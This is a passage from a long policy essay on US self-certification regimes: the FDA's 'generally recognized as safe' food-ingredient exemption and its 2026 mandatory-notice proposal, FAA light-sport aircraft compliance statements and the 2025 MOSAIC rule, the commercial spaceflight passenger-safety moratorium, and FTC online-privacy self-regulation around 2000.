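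The gap from 1976 remains, as the NIH's draft policy only encourages organisations it does not fund to follow it. The agency asked commenters how it might persuade those organisations to do so. In March 2026 ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, asked for a single framework for assessing biological risks regardless of who funds the research. Federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA also cover only recipients of federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend them to everyone and notes that the necessary legislative text already exists.

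## American food ingredients that manufacturers declare safe

Unlike the NIH guidelines, American food law binds every food company. Since 1958, however, it has allowed a company to judge for itself that an ingredient is safe and to sell it without telling the government. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed requiring companies to report these judgements, though companies would still make them.

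### The 1958 exemption

Congress passed the Food Additives Amendment in 1958, when the public was worried about the growing use of chemicals in food. The law required companies to show the FDA that an additive was safe before they could sell it, and to wait until the agency issued a regulation setting the conditions of use. The standard was a reasonable certainty of no harm, since Congress accepted that nobody could prove absolute safety.

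Congress saw no need for the FDA to review vinegar and baking powder in this way, so it wrote an exception into the definition of "food additive". The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016) explains that the term covers almost any substance that ends up in food, except those "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) by qualified experts under the conditions of their intended use. The experts can rely on scientific procedures or, for substances used in food before 1958, on experience of their common use.

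The exemption applies to a particular use of a substance. The FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola drinks at up to 0.02%, but that listing does not cover caffeine in beer.

The law does not specify who decides whether a use is GRAS, or whether a company must send the FDA anything. A GRAS substance is not legally a food additive, so it does not go through the additive approval process. In practice, the company that wants to sell the ingredient decides. If the company is wrong, it has been selling an unapproved additive, and the FDA can act to stop distribution of any food that contains the ingredient. The company bears the burden of showing that the ingredient is GRAS, even after sales begin.

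As written, this test is harder to pass than the one for additives. A company needs evidence of the same quantity and quality, and the evidence must also be public and generally accepted by experts. Unpublished studies can support the case, but it cannot depend on them. Any competent toxicologist could in principle check a GRAS claim from the published literature, but the law does not require anyone outside the company to do so.

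For both GRAS ingredients and adult bicycle helmets, an outside body wrote the standard and the firm checks its own compliance. But a helmet maker has to issue a certificate, while an ingredient maker doesn't have to disclose its conclusion. Congress never described the GRAS exemption as temporary. The term "interim" refers to a later FDA scheme for reviewing companies' conclusions.

### How one ingredient reaches the shops

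Suppose a company extracts a thickener from the seed coat of a tropical bean, names it Tamarel, and wants to put two grams in each pot of yoghurt. Its staff estimate how much Tamarel people would eat and collect the published toxicity studies. The company then pays a consulting firm, which recruits three toxicologists. They read this material and sign a statement that Tamarel is GRAS in yoghurt at that dose.

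The company can now start selling the ingredient without sending its file to the FDA. It may still want the FDA's opinion for commercial reasons. Some food manufacturers require or prefer ingredients that the FDA has reviewed, according to *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

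To get that opinion, Tamarel's maker would send the FDA a GRAS notice. The notice describes the substance, how the company makes it, how much of it people will eat and why experts would consider it safe. A company officer certifies that the notice is complete and balanced and includes any unfavourable information the company knows of. The FDA has 180 days to reply and can take another 90. Its scientists work mainly from the company's summary of the evidence, whereas a food additive petition generally includes the underlying data.

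The FDA replies with one of three letters:

- A "no questions" letter tells the company that the FDA has no questions at this time about its conclusion. The letter adds that the FDA has not made its own determination.
- An "insufficient basis" letter tells the company that its notice does not support the conclusion.
- A "cease to evaluate" letter confirms that the FDA has stopped work at the company's request, which spares the company an unfavourable finding.

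Tamarel can be on sale throughout. GAO's auditors noted that a company may keep marketing an ingredient even after the FDA sends it an "insufficient basis" letter, although the FDA could then take enforcement action.

If the company never notifies the FDA and people fall ill, the agency may not know that Tamarel exists. Foods contain many ingredients, and reports of bad reactions rarely point to one of them. In 2022 consumers and others filed about 400 adverse event reports associated with tara flour, which its seller had judged GRAS. The FDA had never received a notice for it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification Requirement* (2026).

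### From the first list to the 2016 rule

The FDA published its first list of GRAS substances in 1959 and conceded that listing them all would be impracticable. Many companies wrote to ask about ingredients missing from the list. Officials answered with informal opinion letters, which often only the requesting company could see. In 1970 the FDA revoked all the letters it had sent.

In October 1969 the FDA removed cyclamates, a family of artificial sweeteners, from its list of substances "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) because studies had linked them to bladder tumours in rats. President Nixon ordered a re-examination of GRAS substances, and the FDA commissioned an independent review of the evidence, which lasted until 1982. This review was the closest the GRAS system came to systematic outside assessment, but it missed many ingredients that companies had cleared on their own.

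In 1972 the FDA created a voluntary petition process for ingredients that manufacturers declare safe. A company could ask the agency to affirm that its ingredient was "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and the FDA would invite public comments, review the safety evidence in full and publish a regulation with its reasons. This took a lot of staff time, and companies had little need for it because they could already sell the ingredient. From 1987 to 1996 the FDA received fewer than 100 petitions.

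In April 1997 the FDA proposed to replace petitions with the simpler notices described above, and invited companies to send them under an interim policy while it finished the rule. The first notice arrived in 1998. In 2010 GAO warned that the lack of a final rule might be damaging the programme's credibility. The FDA issued the final rule in August 2016, more than 19 years after the proposal.

The interim policy achieved its stated aim of giving the FDA more information about the food supply. By the end of 2015 the agency had filed 614 notices for human food, or about 34 a year, compared with about eight petitions a year before the policy. But the promised final rule made much the same voluntary scheme permanent and left self-certification as secure as before. The delay in issuing it therefore postponed a tidier procedure but no stricter requirements.

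Some commenters on the rule asked the FDA to make notices compulsory. The agency answered that it lacked "express statutory authority" to do so. Opponents then challenged the rule in court, arguing in part that the FDA had handed manufacturers its duty to keep food safe. On 30 September 2021 a federal court in New York upheld the rule. JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS* reports the court's conclusion that the Act can reasonably be read to permit a voluntary scheme.

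The court reasoned that companies could have acted without notifying the FDA even if the agency had issued no rule, and that the rule gave them "no additional authority" (quoted in Sidley's *Food, Drug and Medical Device Update*, 2026). On this view, the freedom to self-certify comes from the 1958 statute, so striking down the rule would have left companies just as free and removed the official channel for reporting.

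### What GAO found in 2010

GAO's auditors concluded that the FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all new GRAS ingredients, mainly because the agency saw only what companies chose to send. From 1998 to 2008 it received 274 notices. It had no questions about 211 and found 16 insufficient. Companies withdrew another 41, and six were still pending. FDA officials could not estimate how many other GRAS judgements companies had made. One international food company told GAO that it made about five a year without notifying the agency.

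The FDA also fell behind on the notices it did receive. It met its 180-day target for 79% of notices received from 1998 to 2004, but for only 44% of completed notices from the next four years. Officials blamed tight budgets, heavier demands on staff and the loss of key people.

The FDA paid even less attention to older ingredients. It had not systematically reconsidered GRAS substances since the 1980s, and it had decided only one of 11 citizen petitions filed about them from 2004 to 2008. Some of those petitions concerned the trans fats in partially hydrogenated oils, which companies had used for many years based on their own GRAS conclusions. In 2015 the FDA determined that experts no longer agreed the oils were safe for any use in human food.

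GAO recommended that the FDA develop a strategy to require basic information from every company that makes a GRAS judgement. The FDA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, but its officials were not very worried about the gaps in their records because they thought GRAS substances usually posed little risk. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) concluded that the FDA had addressed only a few of the criticisms.

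### Who made the safety judgements

GAO had also pointed out that the FDA gave companies no guidance on conflicts of interest among the experts they hired. Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, measured how common such conflicts were. They took all 451 notices that companies had submitted from 1997 to 2012 and classified whoever had made the safety judgement:

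| Who judged the ingredient safe | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 101 | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 60 | 13.3% |
| An expert panel that the manufacturer or a consulting firm chose | 290 | 64.3% |
| A standing panel that a third party chose | 0 | 0% |

Although 216 people served on the 290 panels, ten of them filled 43% of the seats. A total of 225 panels included at least one of those ten, and one person sat on 128.

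The figures in the table are not very surprising, because the law leaves the judgement to the company, and one would expect it to use its own staff or people it had picked. Neltner and colleagues did not test whether any of the judgements were wrong, and they acknowledge that the people who made them may have acted with great integrity. FDA Law Blog's *Setting the Record Straight on GRAS* objects that they took their criteria from a report on medicine, where the financial incentives are far larger and much of the data is secret. That is a reasonable argument about how much the conflicts matter, but it does not affect the counts.

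Neltner and colleagues doubt that a shortage of experts explains the concentration of panel seats, since one professional body alone had certified 1,200 food scientists. They acknowledge that regular panellists may know the rules better, but a company seeking a favourable opinion would also benefit from knowing how a panellist had voted before. "General recognition" can then come to mean recognition by a small group of consultants. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023), which shares two authors with the earlier study, found that the conflicts had persisted ten years later.

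These studies could examine only the notices that companies had submitted. Neltner and colleagues had evidence from just one case outside those notices, and it was more troubling. Reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers led the FDA to ask four makers of caffeinated alcoholic drinks for their GRAS judgements, and none had made one. The makers stopped selling the drinks after the FDA sent warning letters in 2010. Four firms are too few to generalise from, but when companies don't have to submit their judgements, the FDA has no routine way to discover that a company never made one.

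### The rule proposed in August 2026

The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), published on 11 August, proposes making the notices compulsory. The public can comment until 9 December 2026. Kyle Diamantas, the acting FDA commissioner, said the agency lacks "a complete inventory of substances in the domestic food supply", Packaging Dive reported. *From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA also pointed to products that stay on sale after a company drops its notice.

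A proposed FDA rule would require anyone selling a substance as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) to notify the agency of the basis for that conclusion. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) lists exceptions, which include substances the FDA has already authorised by regulation and those with a successful earlier notice. For one year, makers of ingredients already on the market could file a streamlined submission with basic facts about the substance and its uses instead of the full scientific case.

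The proposal looks like a large change until one compares it with the approval process for additives:

| | Food additive | GRAS ingredient now | GRAS ingredient under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company tell the FDA? | Yes | No | Yes, with exceptions |
| Who judges that the use is safe? | The FDA | The company | The company |
| Can sales start before the FDA answers? | No | Yes | Yes |
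| What follows if the company tells the FDA nothing? | The food is unlawful | Nothing | The FDA may review the ingredient sooner |

The company would apply the same criteria as before and could choose the same experts. Tamarel's maker would have to submit its file to the FDA, and anyone could then look up what Tamarel was for and why three toxicologists thought it safe. But the yoghurt containing it could already be on sale, and the FDA's most favourable response would still be that it had no questions.

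Even under the FDA's proposal, ending secrecy would depend on companies' cooperation. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Mandate GRAS Notices for Food Substances* explains that a company's failure to send a notice would not automatically make its food unlawful. The FDA would consider that failure when choosing which ingredients to review after sale, but it can hardly do so for an ingredient it doesn't know about. Food Ingredients First (2026) reports that critics say the proposal has no enforcement mechanism. Large companies with reputations to protect would probably comply. A small firm with little safety evidence would have more reason not to send a notice, so the ingredients that remained hidden might include some of the worst.

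### How much notices would reveal

Nobody knows how many unreported ingredients there are. In its economic analysis of the proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the FDA assumes between 1,000 and 3,000. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study of human food, and the upper one is an assumption.

Past notices give a rough idea of what the FDA might find. By March 2025 it had finished with 1,215 notices for human and animal food. It judged 23 of them insufficient and companies withdrew 231, so about a fifth ended without a "no questions" letter. If the unreported ingredients are similar, the makers of some 200 to 600 of them could not readily get such a letter.

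The true number could be higher or lower. Companies can meet FDA officials informally before filing, and GAO found that some decide not to file if the officials expect the evidence to fall short. That would leave weaker cases among the unreported ingredients. But the international company that GAO interviewed was mostly finding new uses for substances already considered GRAS, which are probably safer than average. A failed notice doesn't prove an ingredient dangerous, since some companies fix the gaps and file again.

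The FDA would also need staff to read the submissions. It has filed 1,309 notices in 27 years, and the streamlined route could bring in a similar number or more within a year. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) raises doubts about the agency's capacity, and GAO's figures on late replies support those doubts. If the staff cannot keep up, the rule would give the FDA an inventory of ingredients but little review of them. An inventory would still have helped with tara flour, because investigators would have known what the ingredient was and who was selling it.

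### Whether the FDA can require notices

Opponents of the proposal can cite the FDA's own statements. The agency said in 2016 that it lacked express authority. Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* notes that FDA guidance in 2017 also told companies they did not have to notify the agency. Opponents can also point to Congress, which in 1997 made notification compulsory for substances in packaging and other materials that touch food, but not for GRAS ingredients. Members have since introduced bills to require it for those ingredients, but none has become law.

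The FDA relies on section 409 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which governs the approval of additives, and on section 701(a), which lets it make regulations to administer the Act efficiently. Food Safety Magazine (2026) covers the dispute over how far section 701(a) reaches. The argument for the FDA is that it has to stop companies from selling unapproved additives, and it cannot tell whether an ingredient is an unapproved additive or a GRAS substance if it does not know the ingredient exists.

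The FDA's 2016 statement leaves room for compulsory notices, because the agency said only that it lacked "express" authority to require them. In the same passage it noted the argument that it had implied authority, left that question open, and said that compulsory notices would need a separate rulemaking. The proposal is that rulemaking. The 2021 ruling doesn't settle the matter either, because the court found the voluntary scheme lawful without deciding that a compulsory one would be unlawful.

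The weak sanction may partly reflect this uncertainty. A rule that collects information and leaves companies free to sell is easier to defend as an administrative measure than one that makes unreported ingredients illegal, which would come close to the premarket review that Congress exempted GRAS substances from. *Self-GRAS No More*, a briefing by the law firm AGG, still expects a significant legal challenge. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the requirement into the Act, and only Congress could abolish the exemption itself.

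## Light aircraft and private spaceflight under two American rules of 2004

In July 2004 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, issued a rule that let makers of small recreational aircraft vouch for their own designs. Five months later, Congress barred the agency for eight years from writing most kinds of rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. That ban was explicit, whereas the dispute over the FDA's powers is about what Congress left unsaid in 1958.

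The aircraft rule had no end date, so it was never formally temporary, and in 2025 the FAA extended the rule's method to larger and faster machines. Congress intended the ban on passenger-safety rules to be temporary but has postponed its expiry at least seven times.

### How a light-sport aircraft gets its certificate

The maker of an ordinary small aeroplane needs two approvals from the FAA, a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the maker's system for building copies of it. AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, says that certifying a new design typically takes many years and tens of millions of dollars, and that many manufacturers had more or less stopped trying.

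A light-sport aircraft needs neither approval. Instead, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the maker declares in a statement of compliance that the aircraft meets a consensus standard, which is a technical standard agreed by a committee of interested parties. A committee at ASTM International, a private standards organisation, writes these standards, and the FAA decides whether to accept them.

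The maker signs a separate statement for every aircraft. According to the FAA's *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012), a policy notice, the statement must:

- identify the aircraft by model and serial number, and name the standard it meets;
- declare that the aircraft matches the maker's design data, under a quality assurance system that also meets the standard;
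- declare that the maker has tested the aircraft on the ground and in flight and found it safe to operate;
- promise to make the operating, maintenance and training documents available to anyone interested;
- promise to look out for safety faults and correct them by sending directives to owners;
- promise the FAA unrestricted access to the maker's facilities.

An intentionally false or misleading statement can break federal aviation regulations.

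An outsider, either an FAA inspector or a private individual the FAA has designated, checks that each finished aircraft is in a condition for safe operation. The inspector might catch a badly fitted control cable, but doesn't review whether the wing was designed to be strong enough, and relies on the manufacturer's statement about the design. When the FAA proposed the rule in 2002, it said it would rely on these statements unless its experience with a particular manufacturer gave it reason not to.

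The division of labour is similar for adult bicycle helmets, except that a federal agency wrote the helmet standard, while the aircraft industry does much of the writing of standards for light-sport aircraft.

### What the FAA found when it visited

The number of light-sport aircraft grew quickly, and the FAA decided to see how the system was working. Between September 2008 and March 2009 its inspectors visited 14 manufacturers and 16 distributors in the United States. They spent an average of eight hours at each company, according to an early, favourable account in AVweb, *FAA Finds Self-Certification Process Effective For LSA*. By then the FAA had certified about 3,000 of the aircraft.

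The final report, issued in May 2010, was much harsher. According to its executive summary, reprinted in Plane & Pilot's *FAA Assessment Report*, most of the facilities could not fully show that they could comply with certain standards, and manufacturers were signing compliance statements for aircraft that might not fully meet those standards. The FAA team concluded that the agency should reconsider "relying solely on the manufacturer's statements of compliance".

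Some manufacturers had no proper quality-control procedures. Distributors often assembled aircraft without using the maker's procedures or records, and the consensus standards did not require distributors to have documented controls of their own. The team also found that the industry knew too little about the rules and standards, as did the FAA's designees, who carried out the only outside inspection.

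None of this proved that the aircraft were unsafe, since a maker may build a strong wing and keep poor records. Randy Babbitt, then head of the FAA, had said in July 2009 that accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were in line with the rest of general aviation, meaning private and other non-airline flying, FlightGlobal reported. Dan Johnson, chairman of the manufacturers' association, called the report "tough love" and pointed out that senior officials were generally satisfied with the safety record, according to AVweb. But a statement of compliance is supposed to be evidence in itself, and if most of the firms signing it cannot back it up, a buyer learns little from it, even if accidents are rare.

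The FAA published its new policy in June 2012, more than three years after the last visit. The agency said that more FAA involvement was warranted, and that it would not treat a firm as the manufacturer if the firm could not substantiate its statement. Without a valid statement from a manufacturer, a new aircraft could not get a light-sport certificate.

Part of the policy dealt with imports. A foreign-built light-sport aircraft has to come from a country that has an airworthiness agreement with the United States, so that the FAA can ask its authorities for help if something goes wrong. Some American firms had received aircraft in pieces from abroad, assembled them and declared themselves the manufacturer. Other aircraft came from countries without an agreement, but a firm in a country with one signed the statement before they were shipped on. In both cases the firm that signed did not, or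 could not, do what it had promised. These aircraft would have been hard to spot from the paperwork alone, because each had a signed statement.

### The Zodiac failures

The Zodiac CH 601 XL, a light-sport aircraft, had suffered several structural failures in flight. The FAA began monitoring it in 2006, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, issued safety recommendations. The FAA's *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010) describes the agency's review of the aircraft's design and operation. Its appendices include a safety directive dated 7 November 2009 and an FAA information bulletin.

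The FAA would have examined an ordinary aeroplane's design before the first sale. Its special review of the Zodiac came only after aircraft had failed in the air, and more than three years after it began monitoring them. This is a serious argument against leaving the design check to the maker. However, another company sold a nearly identical Zodiac as a kit for amateurs to build, and amateur-built aircraft do not need a light-sport statement of compliance. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against the design than against the statement. Type certification could also have missed a structural fault, but it would have given government engineers an earlier chance to find it.

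### The rule of 2025

After the 2010 report, the FAA kept the statement of compliance rather than taking over more of the checking, and it made more aircraft eligible. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification* (2025), usually called MOSAIC, removes the weight limit for light-sport aircraft and allows more seats, higher speeds and retractable landing gear. It also extends the category to helicopters and powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically. The rule's certification provisions took effect on 24 July 2026.

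Some designs that would once have needed a type certificate can now reach the market on the maker's statement. For these designs, the rule comes close to a reversal, in which a government withdraws an outside check. But it applies only to new designs and new aircraft, so an owner cannot move an existing aeroplane with a standard certificate into the light-sport category.

The FAA's main justification was that the safety record since 2004 validated the original requirements. This argument is weaker than it sounds because earlier light-sport aircraft were smaller and slower, and the 2010 report had cast doubt on whether many of them met the standards. A good record can show that these aircraft were tolerably safe, but not that their manufacturers' statements of compliance were accurate or that the same system will work for faster aircraft carrying more people.

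A better argument is that pilots might otherwise fly aircraft that the FAA certifies less rigorously. The FAA's *Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC)*, an overview of the rule, says that the agency wants to make light-sport aircraft more attractive than these, which include experimental aircraft such as those that amateurs build. A pilot who buys a light-sport aircraft instead of an experimental one gets an aircraft built to a recognised standard. The FAA also tries to match its scrutiny to the risk to the public, and its *Summary of MOSAIC Final Rule in Safety Continuum View* (2025) shows that operators still cannot carry paying passengers or cargo in light-sport aircraft.

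The new rule responds to some of the earlier criticism. The FAA's *MOSAIC Rule Frequently Asked Questions* explains that employees who assess compliance must be trained to do so, and that whoever signs the statement must be trained and certified. But the manufacturer is responsible for both the training and the certification.

Outside audits remain limited. A manufacturer must give the FAA at least six months' notice before first delivering a new model so that the agency can schedule an audit, but the FAA conducts one only if it has the resources. AOPA's *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report* described an audit standard that the industry was drafting in 2010 in response to the FAA's report. Sixteen years later, the FAA encourages third-party audits but does not require them. It advises buyers to look up a model's safety record and ask the manufacturer for its training records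 and audit reports.

### Informed consent in private spaceflight

Passengers on private spacecraft have even more to judge for themselves. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 gave the government authority over the safety of people aboard during launch and re-entry, but postponed most of its use. The FAA licenses launches, protects people on the ground, and has basic requirements on matters such as crew qualifications, medical screening and life support. Until the postponement ends, it cannot write general safety rules for the people on board, but it can restrict a design feature or operating practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury or contributed to a dangerous near miss.

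Informed consent takes the place of such rules. The company has to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and tell them that the government has not certified the spacecraft as safe. The passengers then agree to fly. This is looser than the self-certification in the aircraft rule, because the company decides for itself how safe the spacecraft should be for passengers and does not have to declare that it meets any particular standard.

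| | Ordinary small aircraft | Light-sport aircraft | Private spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the design standard for protecting people aboard? | The FAA | An ASTM committee, if the FAA accepts its work | Mostly the company |
| Who checks the design against it? | The FAA | The maker | The company |
| Can an operator sell seats to passengers? | Generally yes | No | Yes, after warning them in writing |

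Oddly, as the last row shows, an operator cannot sell a passenger seat in a light-sport aircraft, which has to meet a recognised standard, but can sell one on a rocket, which does not have to. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, notes that the FAA has licensed SpaceX, Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin to carry people with no regulations for passenger safety.

According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, lawmakers in 2004 expected commercial flights with people aboard to begin soon and did not want to stifle the industry with heavy regulation. They decided to wait until there had been enough flights to show what rules the industry might need. They set the ban to last eight years, and it became known as the "learning period".

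### The moving expiry date

The first commercial flights came much later than Congress had expected, and Congress extended the ban. The Congressional Research Service lists the extensions up to March 2024, and SpaceNews covers the later ones.

| Year of the law | Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act | December 2012 |
| 2012 | FAA Modernization and Reform Act | 1 October 2015 |
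| 2015 | Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act | 1 October 2023 |
| 2023 | Continuing Appropriations Act, 2024 | 1 January 2024 |
| 2023 | Airport and Airway Extension Act of 2023, Part II | 9 March 2024 |
| 2024 | A further short extension | May 2024 |
| 2024 | FAA Reauthorization Act | 1 January 2025 |
| 2024 | Annual defence authorisation act | 1 January 2028 |

The early extensions lasted years, but most of those in 2023 and 2024 lasted only months. They kept the ban in force while Congress considered longer ones. SpaceNews reported that the House Science Committee approved a bill to extend the ban to October 2031, and that a Senate bill proposed a five-year extension. Most of the recent extensions were small parts of large bills that Congress had other strong reasons to pass. The FAA Reauthorization Act, for example, was 1,083 pages long. A member who wanted the ban to expire would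 have had to oppose funding for the government, aviation or defence, or persuade colleagues to remove one clause.

The date does not appear to have changed in 2026. The FAA proposed new commercial space rules in November, but Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* that they cover re-entry risks and the systems that end a flight when a rocket goes wrong. The FAA plans a wider overhaul of its licensing in 2027.

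The end of the ban will not itself produce any passenger-safety rules. In 2023 the FAA estimated that it would need about five years after the ban ended to publish a final rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. If the ban ends in January 2028, that would mean rules in about 2033, nearly three decades after the Act. The FAA may move faster, since GAO reports that it has been preparing for wider oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* notes that the agency has authority over launch and re-entry but not over what happens in between, including in orbit.

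### The SpaceShipTwo crash

In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight over California, killing one of its two pilots and injuring the other. The NTSB found that the co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early. It blamed Scaled Composites, which had built the craft and was testing it, for failing to guard against a single human error of this kind.

The crash was arguably a reason to end the learning period early, since a general rule might have required designers to protect against such mistakes. But it showed little about whether paying passengers understood their risks, because the two men were professional test pilots, and it happened during testing, when companies expect to find faults. The following year, Congress instead extended the ban by eight years, as long as the original period.

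By May 2025 no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died because of a commercial human spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a good record, but it covers few flights. Suppose a type of spacecraft had flown 100 times without a fatal accident. If the true risk of one were 3% per flight, the chance of 100 safe flights in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. So 100 safe flights would make a risk much above 3% unlikely, but they could not show that the risk was below 1%, a level that would still be unacceptable for an airline.

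### Were there too few flights to write rules from?

The lack of flights is also the industry's main argument for keeping the ban. Companies said they did not have enough experience to develop the best practices that regulations could draw on. In 2023 the major industry groups wanted to keep the ban until the industry was more mature, had shared safety knowledge and had made more progress on voluntary standards.

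The argument has some force. Virgin Galactic drops a winged craft from a larger aircraft, while SpaceX launches a capsule on a rocket, and a detailed rule suited to one could be useless or harmful for the other. A rule written around an early design might also discourage companies from trying a safer one. Passengers also choose to take the risk, unlike people who live under a flight path.

RAND examined the question at Congress's request. *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023) recommended letting the ban expire that October. According to Behind the Black's *Report recommends Congress allow full regulation of commercial human spaceflight*, standards bodies including ASTM and ISO had published 20 relevant standards, but outsiders could not confirm that companies had clearly or consistently adopted them. The variety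 of technical approaches also made standards harder to develop.

The industry groups and the RAND researchers saw much the same slow progress on voluntary standards. The industry groups concluded that it was too early to regulate because the standards were not ready, while the RAND researchers concluded that the slow progress did not justify more waiting. RAND's argument is stronger, because if poor progress is enough to justify an extension, companies that want to avoid regulation have a reason not to hurry to adopt the standards.

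The researchers also questioned how informed passengers' consent was. Two of them wrote that people who choose to go to space may not have enough information to assess the safety of the flight, according to Inside Outer Space's *Report flags safety of commercial space travel*. A passenger can understand that spaceflight is dangerous but be unable to tell whether one company is ten times as dangerous as another. Even imperfect published standards would help passengers make that comparison.

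If the ban had ended, the FAA could have started with general duties, such as reporting incidents or analysing the effects of a pilot's mistake, and written detailed rules later. These duties depend less on the shape of the spacecraft, so the shortage of flights is a better reason for modest early rules than for no rules. RAND advised the FAA to set up rulemaking committees and advised Congress to give the agency more resources for them, according to Ex Terra's *Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations Report Released by RAND*.

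Congress also set the deadline in years, an awkward measure because it was waiting for more flights. The flights came late, so the deadline arrived before there was enough experience, and an extension looked reasonable. If the ban had instead ended after a certain number of flights with people aboard, industry delays would have postponed the rules automatically, and Congress would have had less reason to reopen the question. Companies could still have lobbied for a higher number.

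### Why the aircraft got a standard

Light-sport makers were also starting a new industry in 2004, but engineers had been building small aeroplanes for about a century, and the committee could draw on what they knew about wings, engines and stalls. Few people had comparable knowledge of carrying tourists into space. This probably explains much of the difference in how quickly the two industries got standards.

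Light-sport makers also have a stronger incentive than spaceflight companies to get standards written, because they cannot sell a certified aircraft until there is an accepted standard to name in their statements. The 2025 rule required a new set of standards by 24 July 2026, and the FAA's acceptance of them took effect on 16 July. AVweb's *FAA Accepts New MOSAIC Light-Sport Standards* lists standards for aeroplanes, gliders, powered-lift aircraft and gyroplanes, and says that AOPA's representatives helped to develop them. The FAA had not yet accepted a standard for aircraft with simplified flight controls in those categories, so makers could not use that designation for them. A spaceflight company can sell seats while the standards remain unfinished or unused, so it loses nothing by waiting, and each extension of the learning period has let it wait longer.

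## Online privacy seals and transatlantic self-certification

Unlike spaceflight companies, American websites in the late 1990s had a reason to regulate themselves quickly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, let them choose their own privacy practices but warned that it might ask Congress for a law if they did too little to protect privacy. It asked for one in May 2000, but a new chairman dropped the idea in October 2001.

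In July 2000 the European Commission agreed that American companies could receive Europeans' personal data if they certified their own compliance with a set of privacy principles. The EU's highest court has since struck down that arrangement and its successor, and the EU and the United States have rebuilt it each time. Neither the FTC's policy nor the transatlantic agreement had an end date, so neither was formally temporary. The FTC's policy came closer to being temporary, because the agency said openly what might follow if the policy failed.

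### More time for the industry

In 1998 FTC staff surveyed more than 1,400 websites. In the sample representing all American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC concluded that the industry's efforts had "fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers", but it asked Congress for a law only on children's data, which passed four months later. For everyone else it recommended waiting, and said the government might need more authority unless the industry developed broad and effective programmes of its own.

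The FTC judged websites against four principles:

- Notice: the site tells people what it collects and how it uses the information.
- Choice: people can refuse further uses, such as marketing.
- Access: people can see and correct what the site holds about them.
- Security: the site takes reasonable steps to protect the information.

In 1999 Mary Culnan of Georgetown University found that 66% of a sample of busy sites disclosed something about their privacy practices, but only 10% touched on all four principles. A majority of the commissioners again recommended giving the industry more time.

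The industry relied mainly on privacy seals for enforcement. A private organisation licensed a website to display its logo if the site followed certain privacy rules and accepted some monitoring. TRUSTe, the first of these organisations, had licensed more than 1,200 sites by 2000. If the monitoring was real, a seal added an outside assessment to the site's own promise.

### The survey of 2000 and the reversal of 2001

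The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports two surveys that FTC staff carried out in February and March 2000, one of a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and one of 91 of the 100 busiest sites. The rows on the four principles count only sites that collected identifying information.

| | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected identifying information | 97% | 99% |
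| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Covered all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a privacy seal | 8% | 45% |

The staff scored sites generously. A site earned credit for access if customers could update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about it. The staff based the scores on sites' statements and did not test their practices.

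The threat of legislation probably had some effect. The rise in disclosure from 14% to 88% overstates that effect, because the 1998 sample covered all commercial sites and the later one only busy sites. Among the busiest sites, where the comparison is fairer, the share disclosing anything rose from 71% in 1998 to 93% in 1999 and 100% in 2000. But posting a notice is easy, and far fewer sites offered the other protections.

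The commissioners voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law that would set basic standards and let an agency write detailed rules. The FTC could already punish a company for breaking a published privacy promise, because that is a deceptive practice, but in general it could not make a company publish one. Orson Swindle, dissenting in the FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace*, argued that by the majority's standard "no numbers can ever be high enough". He thought the figures for access and security were low because those principles were hard to put into practice. He had a point about the standard, because the FTC had asked for broad and effective self-regulation without saying what figure would satisfy it. Websites could not know how much would be enough to avoid a law.

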